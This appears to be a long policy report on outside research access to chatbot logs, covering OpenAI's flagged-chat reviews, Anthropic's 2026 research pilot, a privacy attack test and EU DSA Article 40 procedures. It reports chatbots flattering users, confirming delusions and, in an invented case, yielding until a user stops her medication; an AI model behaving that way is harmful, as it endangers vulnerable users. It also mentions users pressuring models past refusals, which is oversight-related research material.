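Flagged conversations also need human readers. In November 2025, OpenAI said it was developing security features under which only serious misuse and critical risks might reach "a small, highly vetted team of human reviewers". A small team protects privacy because fewer employees read people's confidences, but it also limits how many people the company can help. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* described a former reviewer who felt as if she read people's diaries for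 a living, and a tiny group that had millions of messages to search and could not keep up with the disturbing ones.

Even when employees read a dangerous conversation, OpenAI did not always act on it. Its software flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT conversations about gun violence. Staff considered reporting the user, but the company decided not to tell the police, according to AInauten's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats*. Police later identified Van Rootselaar as the attacker in the February 2026 mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Canada's minister for AI, Evan Solomon, called the failure to report "very disturbing" and summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa, according to Gadget Review's *Did OpenAI Staff Know About Mass Shooter's Plans?*. Later reporting, summarized in Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces New Scrutiny Over Missed Police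 Alerts*, suggested that employees had also urged the company to notify police about other violent conversations, and that its leaders had not always done so.

The decision looks worse in hindsight than it may have looked at the time. Many people write violent fiction or vent their anger, and a company that reported them all would send police to thousands of harmless users. Even in Moore's logs, which came from people in severe difficulty, 51 of the 133 messages that the model marked as violent were not violent. An outside researcher would have faced the same uncertainty about the chat, and would probably have found it much too late to prevent anything.

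The companies have been more willing to publish damaging findings than critics might expect. OpenAI estimated that more than a million users a week discuss suicidal plans, and Anthropic reported that its model had confirmed people's delusions, that the problem might be growing and that users seemed to like such responses. But OpenAI published its estimates only after the Raine lawsuit and months of press coverage, and outsiders cannot know what else the companies have measured but not published.

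OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT in October 2026, the same month that outsiders were testing what the company had promised parents. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) reported Common Sense Media's finding that protections in the version for teenagers did not work as promised. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) reported an outside finding that the system for warning parents about suicide risk had failed. Testers can find such faults by posing as teenagers, but only OpenAI can search its logs to count the real parents who should have received an alert and did not.

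## Access by a company's permission

On August 26, 2026, Anthropic slightly expanded outside access to its chat logs through a pilot described in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Three outside groups wrote their own questions about how people use Claude. Anthropic used software to answer each group's questions for about 250,000 conversations, and the groups analyzed the totals themselves. The company believes this was the first time outsiders had run public, independent studies of an AI company's usage data. That seems right if "independent" excludes joint projects with company staff, such as OpenAI's studies with Harvard and MIT.

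### How the pilot worked

Anthropic chose three partners it already knew: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models; Stanford's Social and Language Technologies (SALT) Lab; and Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the company wanted expertise that its own team lacked, and groups it could trust to work through the problems of a pilot. The partnerships began in February 2026 with an introduction to Anthropic Insights, the tool formerly called Clio.

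Each group submitted a research proposal and the exact questions Claude would answer about every conversation. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team helped adapt the questions to the tool. The groups then tried them on WildChat, the public collection, where they could read the conversations and check Claude's answers. After final changes, Anthropic's legal and privacy staff reviewed the questions by the standards they apply to the company's own research.

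Anthropic ran the final questions on its own servers and paid for the runs. Each research team got a separate random sample from April and May 2026, covering users on the Free, Pro and Max plans. Stanford's and Oxford's samples came from the Claude.ai chatbot. METR's came from Claude Code, a programming tool, and included only people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. Anthropic staff read every group description before sending it out. The researchers then had about 60 days to analyze the results and share a first draft.

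Neither Anthropic's account of this procedure nor the main text of the Stanford paper mentions an IRB. American rules may not have required one, since Stanford's researchers never received identifiable information and no Anthropic employee co-wrote their paper. Anthropic's own review limited the research more. Its staff normally revise their questions many times over several weeks, but outsiders would have needed a new privacy review before seeing each new set of results. Anthropic says this would have made the studies infeasible, so the partners had to get their questions right on WildChat first. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's real traffic, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use.

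### The contract

The agreements let Anthropic review the work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people violate its usage policies, its confidential information, and research accuracy. Beyond these, the company had no say in the content, and the partners may publish findings that are inconvenient for it. Anthropic says that it asked for some corrections to how the drafts described its tool, and that the findings are solely the researchers' own.

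A company could interpret two of the four grounds broadly. It might consider the failure rate of its safety filters confidential, and it could present almost any dispute over a finding as a dispute over accuracy. There is no sign that Anthropic used either ground this way. It published the exact outputs the partners received, which come to 2,077 rows according to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, so anyone can check what the researchers did with them. But outsiders can't check how Claude turned the conversations into those rows, and Anthropic's Societal Impacts team made the final decision about which rows to share.

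Michael Wagner described Meta's 2020 election studies as "independence by permission", and the phrase fits this pilot too. Anthropic's partners had more freedom than Meta's academics in that they did not have to design their studies jointly with company employees. But they could only count things in past conversations, while Meta's academics could compare consenting users who had been randomly assigned different versions of the service.

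### What the Stanford study found

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 249,834 conversations from April 25 to May 9, 2026. One of its 17 questions was how serious a mistake would be, given whether the user could undo it, who would see it and how much damage it might do. Of the conversations that involved a task, Claude rated 20% ephemeral, 24% operational (moderate stakes, usually inside a team), 44% consequential and 12% high-stakes. Legal and financial questions ranked highest, with about 24% rated high-stakes.

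The top two categories add up to 56% of the conversations that had a task of this kind. Since 34% of all conversations had no such task, the two categories make up about 37% of all conversations, not the "over half of Claude conversations" that Anthropic's post reports. The paper's figure for teaching also covers only some conversations, because the researchers first excluded the 30% in which the user was not trying to learn anything.

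| Finding | Share reported | Share of what | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task was consequential or high-stakes | 56% | Conversations with a task | 37% |
| Claude actively taught the user something | 67% | Conversations in which the user wanted to learn | 47% |
| The user led and Claude assisted | 72% | Conversations that Claude could classify | 71% |
| Something slowed the user down ("friction") | 49.7% | All conversations | 49.7% |
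| The user took active steps to fix the friction | 78.7% | Conversations with friction | 39% |

"Consequential" is also a broad label, since the instructions to the model give a client email that needs careful wording as an example. Even so, 37% of a random sample is a large share, and it is evidence against the idea that people use chatbots mainly for trivial things.

People seemed to put more effort into serious tasks. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns for ephemeral tasks and 12.4 for high-stakes ones, and the share in which people mainly used Claude's answer unchanged fell from 21% to 13%. Reworking the answer was the most common response at every level. It peaked at 60% for consequential tasks, then dropped to 52% for high-stakes ones, where more people asked for explanations instead. Shao and colleagues worry that this shift may weaken human oversight of the tasks where it matters most.

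Friction came from the model alone in 38.6% of cases, from the user alone in 19.4%, and from both in 42%, typically because a vague request led Claude to misunderstand. Friction was often productive, as in 81.5% of cases where users challenged Claude's reasoning, though this figure relies on Claude's ratings of conversations with Claude.

Some of these measures, which the researchers did not design to find harm, would make a harmful conversation look healthy. Marta, the invented user who wants to stop taking lithium, makes her own decision and argues until the chatbot gives in, so Claude would probably classify her as leading the work. The researchers also coded the use of urgency, emotional pressure or claims of authority to get past a refusal as active recovery from friction, so Marta would be part of the 78.7%.

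There is also little evidence that Claude scored the conversations correctly. For each question, the team labeled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared the labels with Claude's. The labels matched 56% of the time at first, and the team reworded the questions until all ten matched. Even with a perfect score on ten fresh conversations, Claude's true accuracy could still be as low as 74%, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 5%. The team's result is weaker evidence because the same ten conversations guided the rewording.

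A second check used 10,000 WildChat conversations to measure how evenly Claude spread its labels. If there are *K* possible labels and label *i* has a share *p*ᵢ of the conversations, the score is

*H* = −(Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ) / log *K*,

which is 0 when every conversation gets the same label and 1 when all labels are equally common. The question about stakes scored 0.75. This shows that Claude was not giving every conversation the same answer, but labels chosen by rolling a fair die would score close to 1. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test the labels on Claude's own conversations, since they could not read any.

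### The Oxford and METR studies

In early December 2026, Anthropic's post still described the Oxford and METR papers as unfinished. Most public information about their findings comes from the company's summary.

The Oxford laboratory studied how people feel while using Claude. Users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. They also tended to engage more intellectually when it behaved eccentrically. The links between absorption, frustration and enjoyment resembled those in a separate study of everyday web browsing.

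These patterns don't show that Claude's manner changes anyone's mood, because users who are already cheerful may just as easily be prompting Claude's warm replies. Claude also had to infer users' feelings from what they typed. The accuracy figures published for the tool in 2024 cover only conversation topics, and Anthropic warns against citing them for judgments about users' emotions or the model's behavior, the two things Oxford asked about.

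METR estimated how much time people save by using Claude Code. The measure is a ratio,

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / estimated time with AI,

and Claude guesses the top number from the conversation. METR's sample spanned the release of a new Claude model so that it could compare use before and after. Early results suggest that newer models save considerably more time than older ones.

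METR compared Claude's guesses with known completion times from an earlier study of developers and found that the two were correlated. This is reassuring, but the guesses could still be far off. If Claude always guessed twice the true time, the correlation would be perfect and every saving would look twice as big. A comparison between two models would still be valid, as long as the error was equally large for both and people didn't bring harder tasks to the new model.

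METR had used the same ratio in February 2026 on transcripts it could read. One worry was that messages written by software might be mistaken for ones typed by a person, which would distort the estimate of working time. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) reports that a spot check of 100 messages from the most advanced user found no obvious mistakes. METR could not make this simple check on Anthropic's data.

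METR's study is still a useful test of Anthropic's own work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers a similar subject, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. If METR reaches a less flattering conclusion, readers can compare the two. But both studies rely on Claude to interpret the sessions, so they could make the same mistakes.

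### Redactions and the privacy audit

Anthropic's staff removed or edited a small part of each group's results. The percentages below cover the summaries Claude wrote in its own words, not the questions with a fixed list of answers.

| Study | Groups of conversations removed or edited | Conversations in those groups |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

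Oxford's figures leave out one question, which Anthropic removed because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading descriptions. Otherwise, when results revealed misuse of Claude, the company withheld only descriptions of how users got around its safeguards and shared what they had been trying to do. It told the researchers about each change and the reason for it. Shao and colleagues instead say that Anthropic removed conversations that broke the usage policies. Anthropic's account is more detailed, and if it is right, most of the misuse is still in the published data.

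Cuts of 3% or 4% hardly affect a study of how people work, but they are large compared with the frequency of rare harms. Anthropic had found severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations, and the cuts to Stanford's results affected more than 50 times that share. Such cuts would also remove the material a researcher needed to study how people talk Claude out of its safety rules.

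Before publishing the data, Anthropic gave it to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify someone. The company had written a threat model, a description of who might attack the data, with what resources and why. The attacker it describes is a competent outsider who knows how the tool works and can use the whole web, social media, public records and the best AI models. This description draws on the "motivated intruder" test of the UK's data protection regulator.

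The attack succeeds if the outsider links a named person to a conversation, learns a sensitive fact about someone, exposes a small recognizable group or uncovers an organization's private plans. The outsider doesn't have to narrow the data down to one person. A group of twenty possible people may be too small to protect their privacy if the conversation is about ending a relationship, but large enough if it is about swimming.

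The Imperial team identified no users and found no violation of the threat model. It did link one group of conversations to a popular open-source project, because the group's description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. The privacy risk is slight, since this exposes software that many unrelated people use rather than a person. Anthropic nevertheless plans to raise the minimum number of users in a group substantially, which will make it harder for outsiders to see anything rare.

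The test covers only what an attacker can do with published results, whereas Annamalai and colleagues' attack on a copy of Clio relied on planted conversations. Anthropic considers such an attack impractical here because it publishes the dates of a sample only after the study, and the planted conversations would have to be randomly selected from an enormous volume of traffic. This is a good answer for one-off studies, but it would be less convincing for a permanent program that sampled conversations every month.

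### Limits of the design

Researchers who cannot read a conversation cannot find out why Claude put it in a surprising category. Two runs on the same data also produce different groups, so a difference in size between two groups may mean nothing. Each conversation goes into only one group, although about 10% cover several topics.

The tool also tends to make conversations sound worse than they are. If someone asks what Claude did wrong without allowing the answer "nothing", Claude will find a fault in every conversation. The instructions for naming groups are also weighted slightly toward descriptions of harmful behavior, which helps safety staff spot problems but misleads anyone who wants to count them. According to Anthropic, ordinary agreement with a user can become "uncritical sycophancy" in a group's description, and a correct answer without caveats "overconfidence". The company recommends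 adding a "nothing notable" option or first filtering the conversations with a separate classifier. It says group descriptions cannot support strong claims about how common a harm is.

This advice is sound but also convenient for Anthropic, which can cite it in reply to any alarming result from an outsider. Researchers can best protect themselves by using fixed categories from the start, as Stanford did for the stakes of a task. This avoids the exaggerated descriptions, though Claude can still choose the wrong category.

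The pilot did not follow users from one conversation to the next. Under the threat model, separate studies count as safe partly because each draws its own random sample, and Anthropic says it would have to reconsider this if it ever supported research over time. The samples also excluded everyone who uses Claude through a Team or Enterprise account or the API. API customers include companies that build their own chatbots on Claude, so none of the three groups could have seen conversations from a companion app or therapy service built that way.

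### Could the pilot have found a rare harm?

If Stanford's sample had the same 0.076% rate of severe reality distortion that Anthropic's researchers reported, it would contain about 190 such conversations. Stanford's question about what users wanted produced 185 groups averaging 1,350 conversations each. Even if all 190 were in one average-sized group, they would make up only a seventh of it. More likely, they would be scattered among groups about health, relationships and spirituality. A reader of the results might not notice them, although the tool tends to emphasize the most worrying conversations in a group, which could help.

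A researcher who already suspected the harm could ask about it directly. With 190 true cases, chance alone would make the count uncertain by about plus or minus 14%, which is good enough for most purposes. The model's mistakes matter more. If Claude wrongly flagged one in a thousand ordinary conversations, it would add about 250 false cases to the 190 real ones, and the researcher could not read the conversations to tell them apart.

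Rarer harms would be missing from the released data. If Anthropic released only groups of at least 50 conversations (a number chosen for illustration), a harm would need to occur in about one conversation in 5,000 to get its own group. A harm that occurred in one in 100,000 would appear only two or three times in the sample. If the list of categories is fixed, a researcher can sometimes work out a hidden count by subtracting the published counts from the total, but still wouldn't know what happened in those conversations.

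Random samples are even less suited to studying harms that develop slowly over many conversations. A sample would probably include none of a given user's conversations, or at best one or two with nothing to link them.

The design is much better at detecting a sudden change. To detect a doubling of the 0.076% rate after a model update, researchers would need about 31,000 conversations from before the update and as many from after it, or about 58,000 from each period if Claude wrongly flagged one in a thousand. A sample of 250,000 split evenly between the two periods would be more than enough, and METR's sample already spanned a release. A psychiatrist with METR's access could have checked whether Claude confirmed delusions more often after that release than before it.

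None of the three groups set out to measure delusions or self-harm. They would also have been too slow in an emergency, since the first public results came six months after the partnerships began. OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 lasted only days. A study like this would not have stopped the harm, but it could have shown afterwards how much the update did, which nobody outside OpenAI has been able to establish.

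Anthropic says the pilot was slow and expensive to run, and it has not decided whether it can expand the program. Researchers can fill in a form to express interest, but doing so does not entitle them to a decision by any set date.

### What OpenAI offers

OpenAI's joint studies with Harvard and MIT did not give independent researchers general access to the company's logs. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), from the MIT collaboration, gives "limited access to comprehensive, ethically obtained interaction data" as one reason the effects of chatbot use on emotional well-being are hard to study.

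In January 2026, the company also announced its EMEA Youth & Wellbeing Grant, which set aside €500,000 for organizations and researchers in Europe, the Middle East and Africa who work on young people's safety with AI. The money helps with recruiting families and paying clinicians, which are obstacles in research on teenagers, but the program did not offer chat logs. A grantee who wanted to know how ChatGPT answers distressed 15-year-olds would still have to persuade teenagers and their parents to donate chats, or use a model to simulate the teenager.

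| Offer | Who writes the questions | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot | The outside researchers | Grouped summaries and counts |
| OpenAI's study with Harvard | OpenAI and the academic together | Aggregate results |
| OpenAI Signals | OpenAI | Public statistics on broad topics |
| OpenAI's youth grant | The outside researchers | Money |

In this comparison, Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outsiders access, because only its pilot let them use a company's real chatbot conversations to study their own questions. But the pilot helped three groups in a year, and Anthropic chose all of them.

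### The dispute over evaluators' reports

A separate dispute in autumn 2026 shows how much control a company can have over publication. It involved outside evaluators, who test AI models for dangerous abilities and check companies' safety claims, not researchers who study chat logs.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside them would take trade secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having company staff observe the evaluators at work and barring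 evaluators from working at two AI companies at once.

Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least October 5, but that by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports from new evaluators who are still learning about its models. OpenAI denied wanting to approve entire reports and said evaluators could disclose when it had made large cuts.

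For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say how far they depended on the redacted evidence.

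Anthropic had less reason to cut material in the chat pilot, and cut much less, because usage statistics contain fewer trade secrets than a company's research plans. But the pilot's contract also includes confidential information among its four grounds for review. A future study of how often Claude's safety filters miss a suicidal user would give Anthropic more reason to cut material on that ground than a study of how people draft legal letters.

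## Access required by law

Anthropic can end its pilot for outside researchers at any time, but the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a way to get data that does not depend on a company's goodwill. Article 40 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU to share data with outside researchers. Lawmakers had services such as Facebook and Google Search in mind, but the European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of covered services on August 31, 2026.

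### Two routes to data

Article 40 contains two procedures, one for data that only the company can see and one for data that anyone can see on the service. The Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, explains both in *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025).

| | Non-public data: Article 40(4) | Public data: Article 40(12) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on an application | The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base | The company |
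| Must the researcher belong to a research organization? | Yes | No |
| Must the researcher be in the EU? | No | No |
| Time limit | 80 working days for the first decision | "Without undue delay" |
| In use since | October 2025 | 2023 |

Both routes require researchers to be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and show that they need it. The former engineer who pays for her own chatbot research could ask for public data but not for chat logs.

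### From application to data

A vetted researcher is someone whom a national regulator has approved to receive non-public data for one project. Applicants can work for a university or for a nonprofit whose main purpose is research, and they must promise to publish their results free of charge. The research must concern risks in the EU, but according to a policy paper from the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, the researchers may live anywhere, so a team at Stanford could apply.

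The project must study a "systemic risk" or test whether a company's measures reduce such a risk. Article 34 of the act lists these risks, which include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. Delusions linked to chatbot use fit the last category fairly easily. The act sets no minimum number of victims, so a regulator would have to judge whether a harm that affects one user in 100,000 is systemic.

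The act became law in 2022, but the route to non-public data opened only after the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) supplied the detailed procedure. It works as follows:

1. The lead researcher applies through an EU website, either to the regulator at home or to the one where the company has its EU base. The second regulator makes the decision in both cases. For ChatGPT, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.
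2. Within 80 working days, the regulator either sends the company a "reasoned request", which names the data, the dates of access and the means of delivery, or tells the researcher why it will not. It can take longer if it gives reasons.
3. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, on two grounds only. It can say that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the regulator has another 15 days to decide.
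4. A company that still disagrees can ask for mediation at its own expense. The regulator may decline, and its decision stands if the mediation fails.

Tech Policy Press' *Time to Deliver* adds up the deadlines, including up to 65 working days for mediation, to a maximum of 175 working days. At that pace, a psychiatrist who applied for ChatGPT data on January 4, 2027, could wait until early September. The process can take even longer, because the regulator can extend its first deadline and the company can go to court.

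The regulator also decides how the researcher gets the data. The company may send a copy, or it may place the data in a secure environment where the researcher can analyze but not remove it. Whoever runs that environment must log every access and provide enough computing power for the project. Companies can't forbid standard analytical tools unless the regulator's request includes that restriction. They must also supply documentation such as codebooks and changelogs.

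The regulation lists examples of data researchers may request, including histories of what individual users saw, content moderation records and A/B test results. Such data would have helped in two earlier disputes. The changelog of Facebook's algorithm would have shown which of the 63 emergency changes overlapped with the 2020 election experiment, and OpenAI's A/B test of its sycophantic update could have shown what the company knew before the release.

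Under the regulation, a company's commercial interest can justify changing how it delivers data, but does not automatically justify refusing to deliver it. A regulator decides under Article 40 whether the company's claim of confidentiality is good enough, whereas in Anthropic's pilot the company itself reviewed the results for confidential information.

However, neither the act nor the regulation defines "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that companies take advantage of this by interpreting the word to mean aggregated, anonymous, ready-made datasets. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the regulation's examples, several of which concern individual users, but a company could still use it to prolong a dispute.

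The regulation does not require approval by an ethics board, though a university may still insist on it. Academics who use Article 40 could therefore face two reviews, and the regulator's is likely to be harder.

### The first year of vetted access

In a September 2025 survey by the Irish regulator, 103 researchers said they planned a total of 602 requests through the new route within a year, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Year On and What’s Next*. By May 19, 2026, regulators across the EU had received 49, mostly about social media, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reports that an official said that month that nobody had yet obtained data.

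Regulators had still approved no applications by mid-September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said in a talk that Axel Bruns summarized (Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*). She said applicants faced several rounds of questions from regulators and strict security standards, and had to apply separately for each platform. The catalogues in which companies must describe their data were superficial, so applicants often had to guess what data a company held.

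On October 28, 2025, the day the website opened, Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi applied for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election, including internal moderation guidelines. Their team had two computer scientists and a lawyer, and two members had taken part in a trial run of the procedure. The Irish regulator rejected the application on February 19, 2026, for failing five of seven requirements. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi explain that they could not prove they were researchers, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority.

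They mostly blame themselves for treating the application like a grant proposal, when it was a legal request that a company could challenge in court. They advise others to involve their university's lawyers and its data protection and security staff from the start. This advice suits a large university, but a small research nonprofit may have no such staff. Applicants withdrew six of the eight applications the German regulator had received by the end of 2025, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

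No one is known to have passed this review in its first eleven months, whereas ethics boards have usually approved studies of chats. A strict regulator may still be right to reject a weak application for millions of people's data.

### Enforcement on public data

The route to public data has a longer record, and the Commission has fined one company, X, over it. The fine, issued in December 2025, was €120 million, of which €40 million was for obstructing researchers. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes the decision, which a US congressional committee published. For five months after the duty took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 its acceptance rate was 4.7%, and only three employees, all part-time, assessed applications.

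The Commission found that X broke the law by rejecting researchers because they lived outside the EU or lacked an affiliation, and by steering rejected applicants toward its paid API. It also concluded that a platform can't use its terms of service to stop eligible researchers from scraping public data. In the United States, Judge Breyer left that question open when he dismissed X's case against the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

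X challenged the fine in the EU's General Court in February 2026, according to Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*. In July the Commission accepted X's plan to provide free access, process applications faster and change its terms on scraping. X has six months to carry it out. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) acknowledges that the board of national regulators had called the plan insufficient, mainly because of how X proposed to audit it.

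On February 17, 2026, an appeal court in Berlin ordered X to give the nonprofit Democracy Reporting International public data for a study of the Hungarian elections. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, whose organizations brought the case, say in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (2026) that the ruling confirmed that Article 40(12) gives researchers a right they can enforce themselves, in their own country. Other German courts do not have to follow the ruling, and it helps less with chat logs because applicants for non-public data first need a decision from a regulator, usually under Irish law.

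The cases against Meta and TikTok are less advanced. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that both had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025)). Companies can respond to a preliminary finding before any final decision. TikTok told TechInformed that almost 1,000 research teams already had access and that loosening its safeguards would put the DSA and the GDPR "in direct tension". When the Commission reviewed its enforcement of researcher access in May 2026, the only fine it mentioned was the one on X.

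Researchers whose access is approved may still get incomplete data. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) describes an audit in which researchers recorded what Instagram and TikTok showed to test accounts during two elections, then looked for the same posts in the companies' research tools. Instagram's minimum follower count alone excluded 49.35% of the posts. TikTok's tool supplied 32 of the 186 pieces of information that its website sends to a browser, and the missing ones largely reflected the company's own decisions, such as moderation labels. Researchers could use donated chat histories to check OpenAI's data in a similar way, but only roughly, because donors are not typical users.

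### ChatGPT as a search engine

The EU's Digital Services Act has no category for chatbots. It defines a search engine as a service that answers users' queries by searching, in principle, the whole web, and that can return results in any format. ChatGPT did not fit this definition when it answered only from what its model had learned in training, but it can now search the web. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* argued in February 2026 that "any format" includes a written answer as well as a list of links.

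The Commission agreed and called ChatGPT a "hybrid service". It was the first AI chatbot to receive this status, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). OpenAI had reported an average of 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, up from 120.4 million in October 2025. The Commission relied on this figure without endorsing how OpenAI calculated it.

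The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) gives OpenAI four months, until January 2027, to comply. The company will then have to assess systemic risks every year, reduce them, pay for independent audits and give data to researchers. It must also assess risks before releasing any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) expects this to be harder for AI companies because their models change so often. OpenAI might well have regarded its April 2025 update as too routine to need such an assessment. Fines for violations can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

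The designation applies to one chatbot. Claude is not on the list, and neither are Character.AI and Replika, whose users may be more likely to become emotionally attached. Researchers who want logs from these other chatbots must still ask the companies or their users.

ChatGPT also has little public data for researchers to request under Article 40(12). Links that users have shared would probably qualify. The answers ChatGPT gives to visitors without an account might also qualify, and researchers could then collect them automatically regardless of OpenAI's terms. Those answers would help with tests that use simulated users, but not with studies of real conversations.

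### Search results or ordinary chats?

Most of what safety researchers want to see is in ordinary conversations, and lawyers disagree about whether Article 40 covers them. The argument that it does starts from Article 40(4), which gives access for research on the systemic risks described in Article 34. Article 34 covers risks from a service "and its related systems" and from the way people use it. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026), Mathias Vermeulen and Laureline Lemoine, of a Brussels consultancy, think there is a case for treating the chat function as a related system. They also note that the designation decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions.

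The way ChatGPT works supports them. When someone asks a question, a model interprets it, decides whether to search the web, chooses what to use and writes the answer. The same model also writes answers that involve no search, and earlier messages can affect what it searches for later. A researcher studying why ChatGPT gives a distressed user bad information would have trouble separating the search from the conversation around it. The Commission's own investigative powers extend, "where applicable", to any related system, according to the Law Society Gazette's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026).

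The Commission designated ChatGPT based on the number of people who used its search function, whom Vermeulen and Lemoine describe as only a portion of its users. It designated Snapchat for its social network rather than its messages, and WhatsApp for the users of its public Channels. OpenAI could likewise argue that ordinary chats are a separate service that the designation doesn't cover, since a model that answers from memory doesn't search websites.

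It could add that "related systems" means supporting systems, since the act's examples include software that recommends content, moderates it or selects ads. Chat is ChatGPT's main function and search is an addition, so it would be odd for the law to treat chat as a system that supports search.

The comparison with WhatsApp is weaker than it looks, because WhatsApp only carries messages between people, whereas OpenAI's model writes half of every chat and can cause the harm itself. But the argument about supporting systems is serious, and no court has ruled on it.

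The answer may be different for different kinds of data. The table gives a rough estimate of how strong a researcher's claim would be.

| Data | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|
| Web searches, the sources ChatGPT chose and the answers based on them | Strong |
| Other messages in a conversation that included a search | Fairly strong, because they shape the search and the answer |
| Conversations with no search | Uncertain; depends on the meaning of "related systems" |
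| Conversations in other companies' apps that use OpenAI's models | Weak, because these are different services |

Suppose Marta lived in Lyon and used ChatGPT. If it searched the web for the side effects of lithium in the first week, a researcher would have a good claim to that conversation. If she opened a new chat in the third week and ChatGPT encouraged her to stop taking her tablets, but did not search the web, OpenAI could refuse to share that conversation. The narrower interpretation would therefore remove much of the evidence about harms that develop slowly. It would also bias estimates of how common they are, since people who confide in a chatbot probably trigger fewer searches than people who ask it for facts.

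OpenAI would probably have to raise this objection in court, because neither of the two grounds for requesting changes covers a claim that the law doesn't cover the data. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, by the Irish law firm Matheson, explains that a company that thinks a researcher has no right to any data may need to appeal under Irish broadcasting law, within tight time limits. The first psychiatrist to ask for ordinary chats could wait years for a final answer. It would be safer to ask first for A/B test results, the company's own counts of users in distress, or conversations that included a search.

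### Sharing chats under the GDPR

European privacy law does not prevent a company from giving researchers chats, even those about health. According to the 2025 regulation, once a regulator has issued a request, Article 40 creates a legal obligation, which the GDPR accepts as a basis for handing over personal data. For sensitive data, such as health information, the company can rely on the GDPR's exception for substantial public interest. It does not need each user's consent.

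This removes the company lawyer's best argument for refusing to send Marta's log to the professor. In the United States, the company could choose to disclose the log, but it might have to defend that choice to the FTC. In the EU, it would have to disclose the data named in the request, but no other data.

The researchers need their own legal basis. The regulator checks whether they have one and whether they have assessed the risks to users, and it can consult the data protection authority. A company that finds systemic risks in its service will probably also have to carry out a formal privacy assessment, according to the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which the board of European data protection authorities adopted in final form in September.

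The main limit is that access must be necessary and proportionate, so researchers must request the least revealing data that can answer their question. Monthly counts would be enough to see whether reports of distress doubled after an update, but researchers studying how a delusion develops would need the full text of long conversations. Replacing names with codes would not make that text anonymous. A regulator would almost certainly require them to work in a secure environment, and would have good reason to refuse a downloadable copy.

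A prevalence study falls between these two cases, and it can expose far fewer people than its sample size suggests. Suppose researchers place the conversations of 600,000 users in a secure environment and have a model search them for signs of psychosis or mania. If it flags 0.07% of users, the rate OpenAI reported, they would need to read the conversations of 420 people. If they confirm 300 cases, at least 0.05% of the sample showed such signs. Outsiders could not count false alarms this way with either OpenAI's published estimate or Anthropic's pilot.

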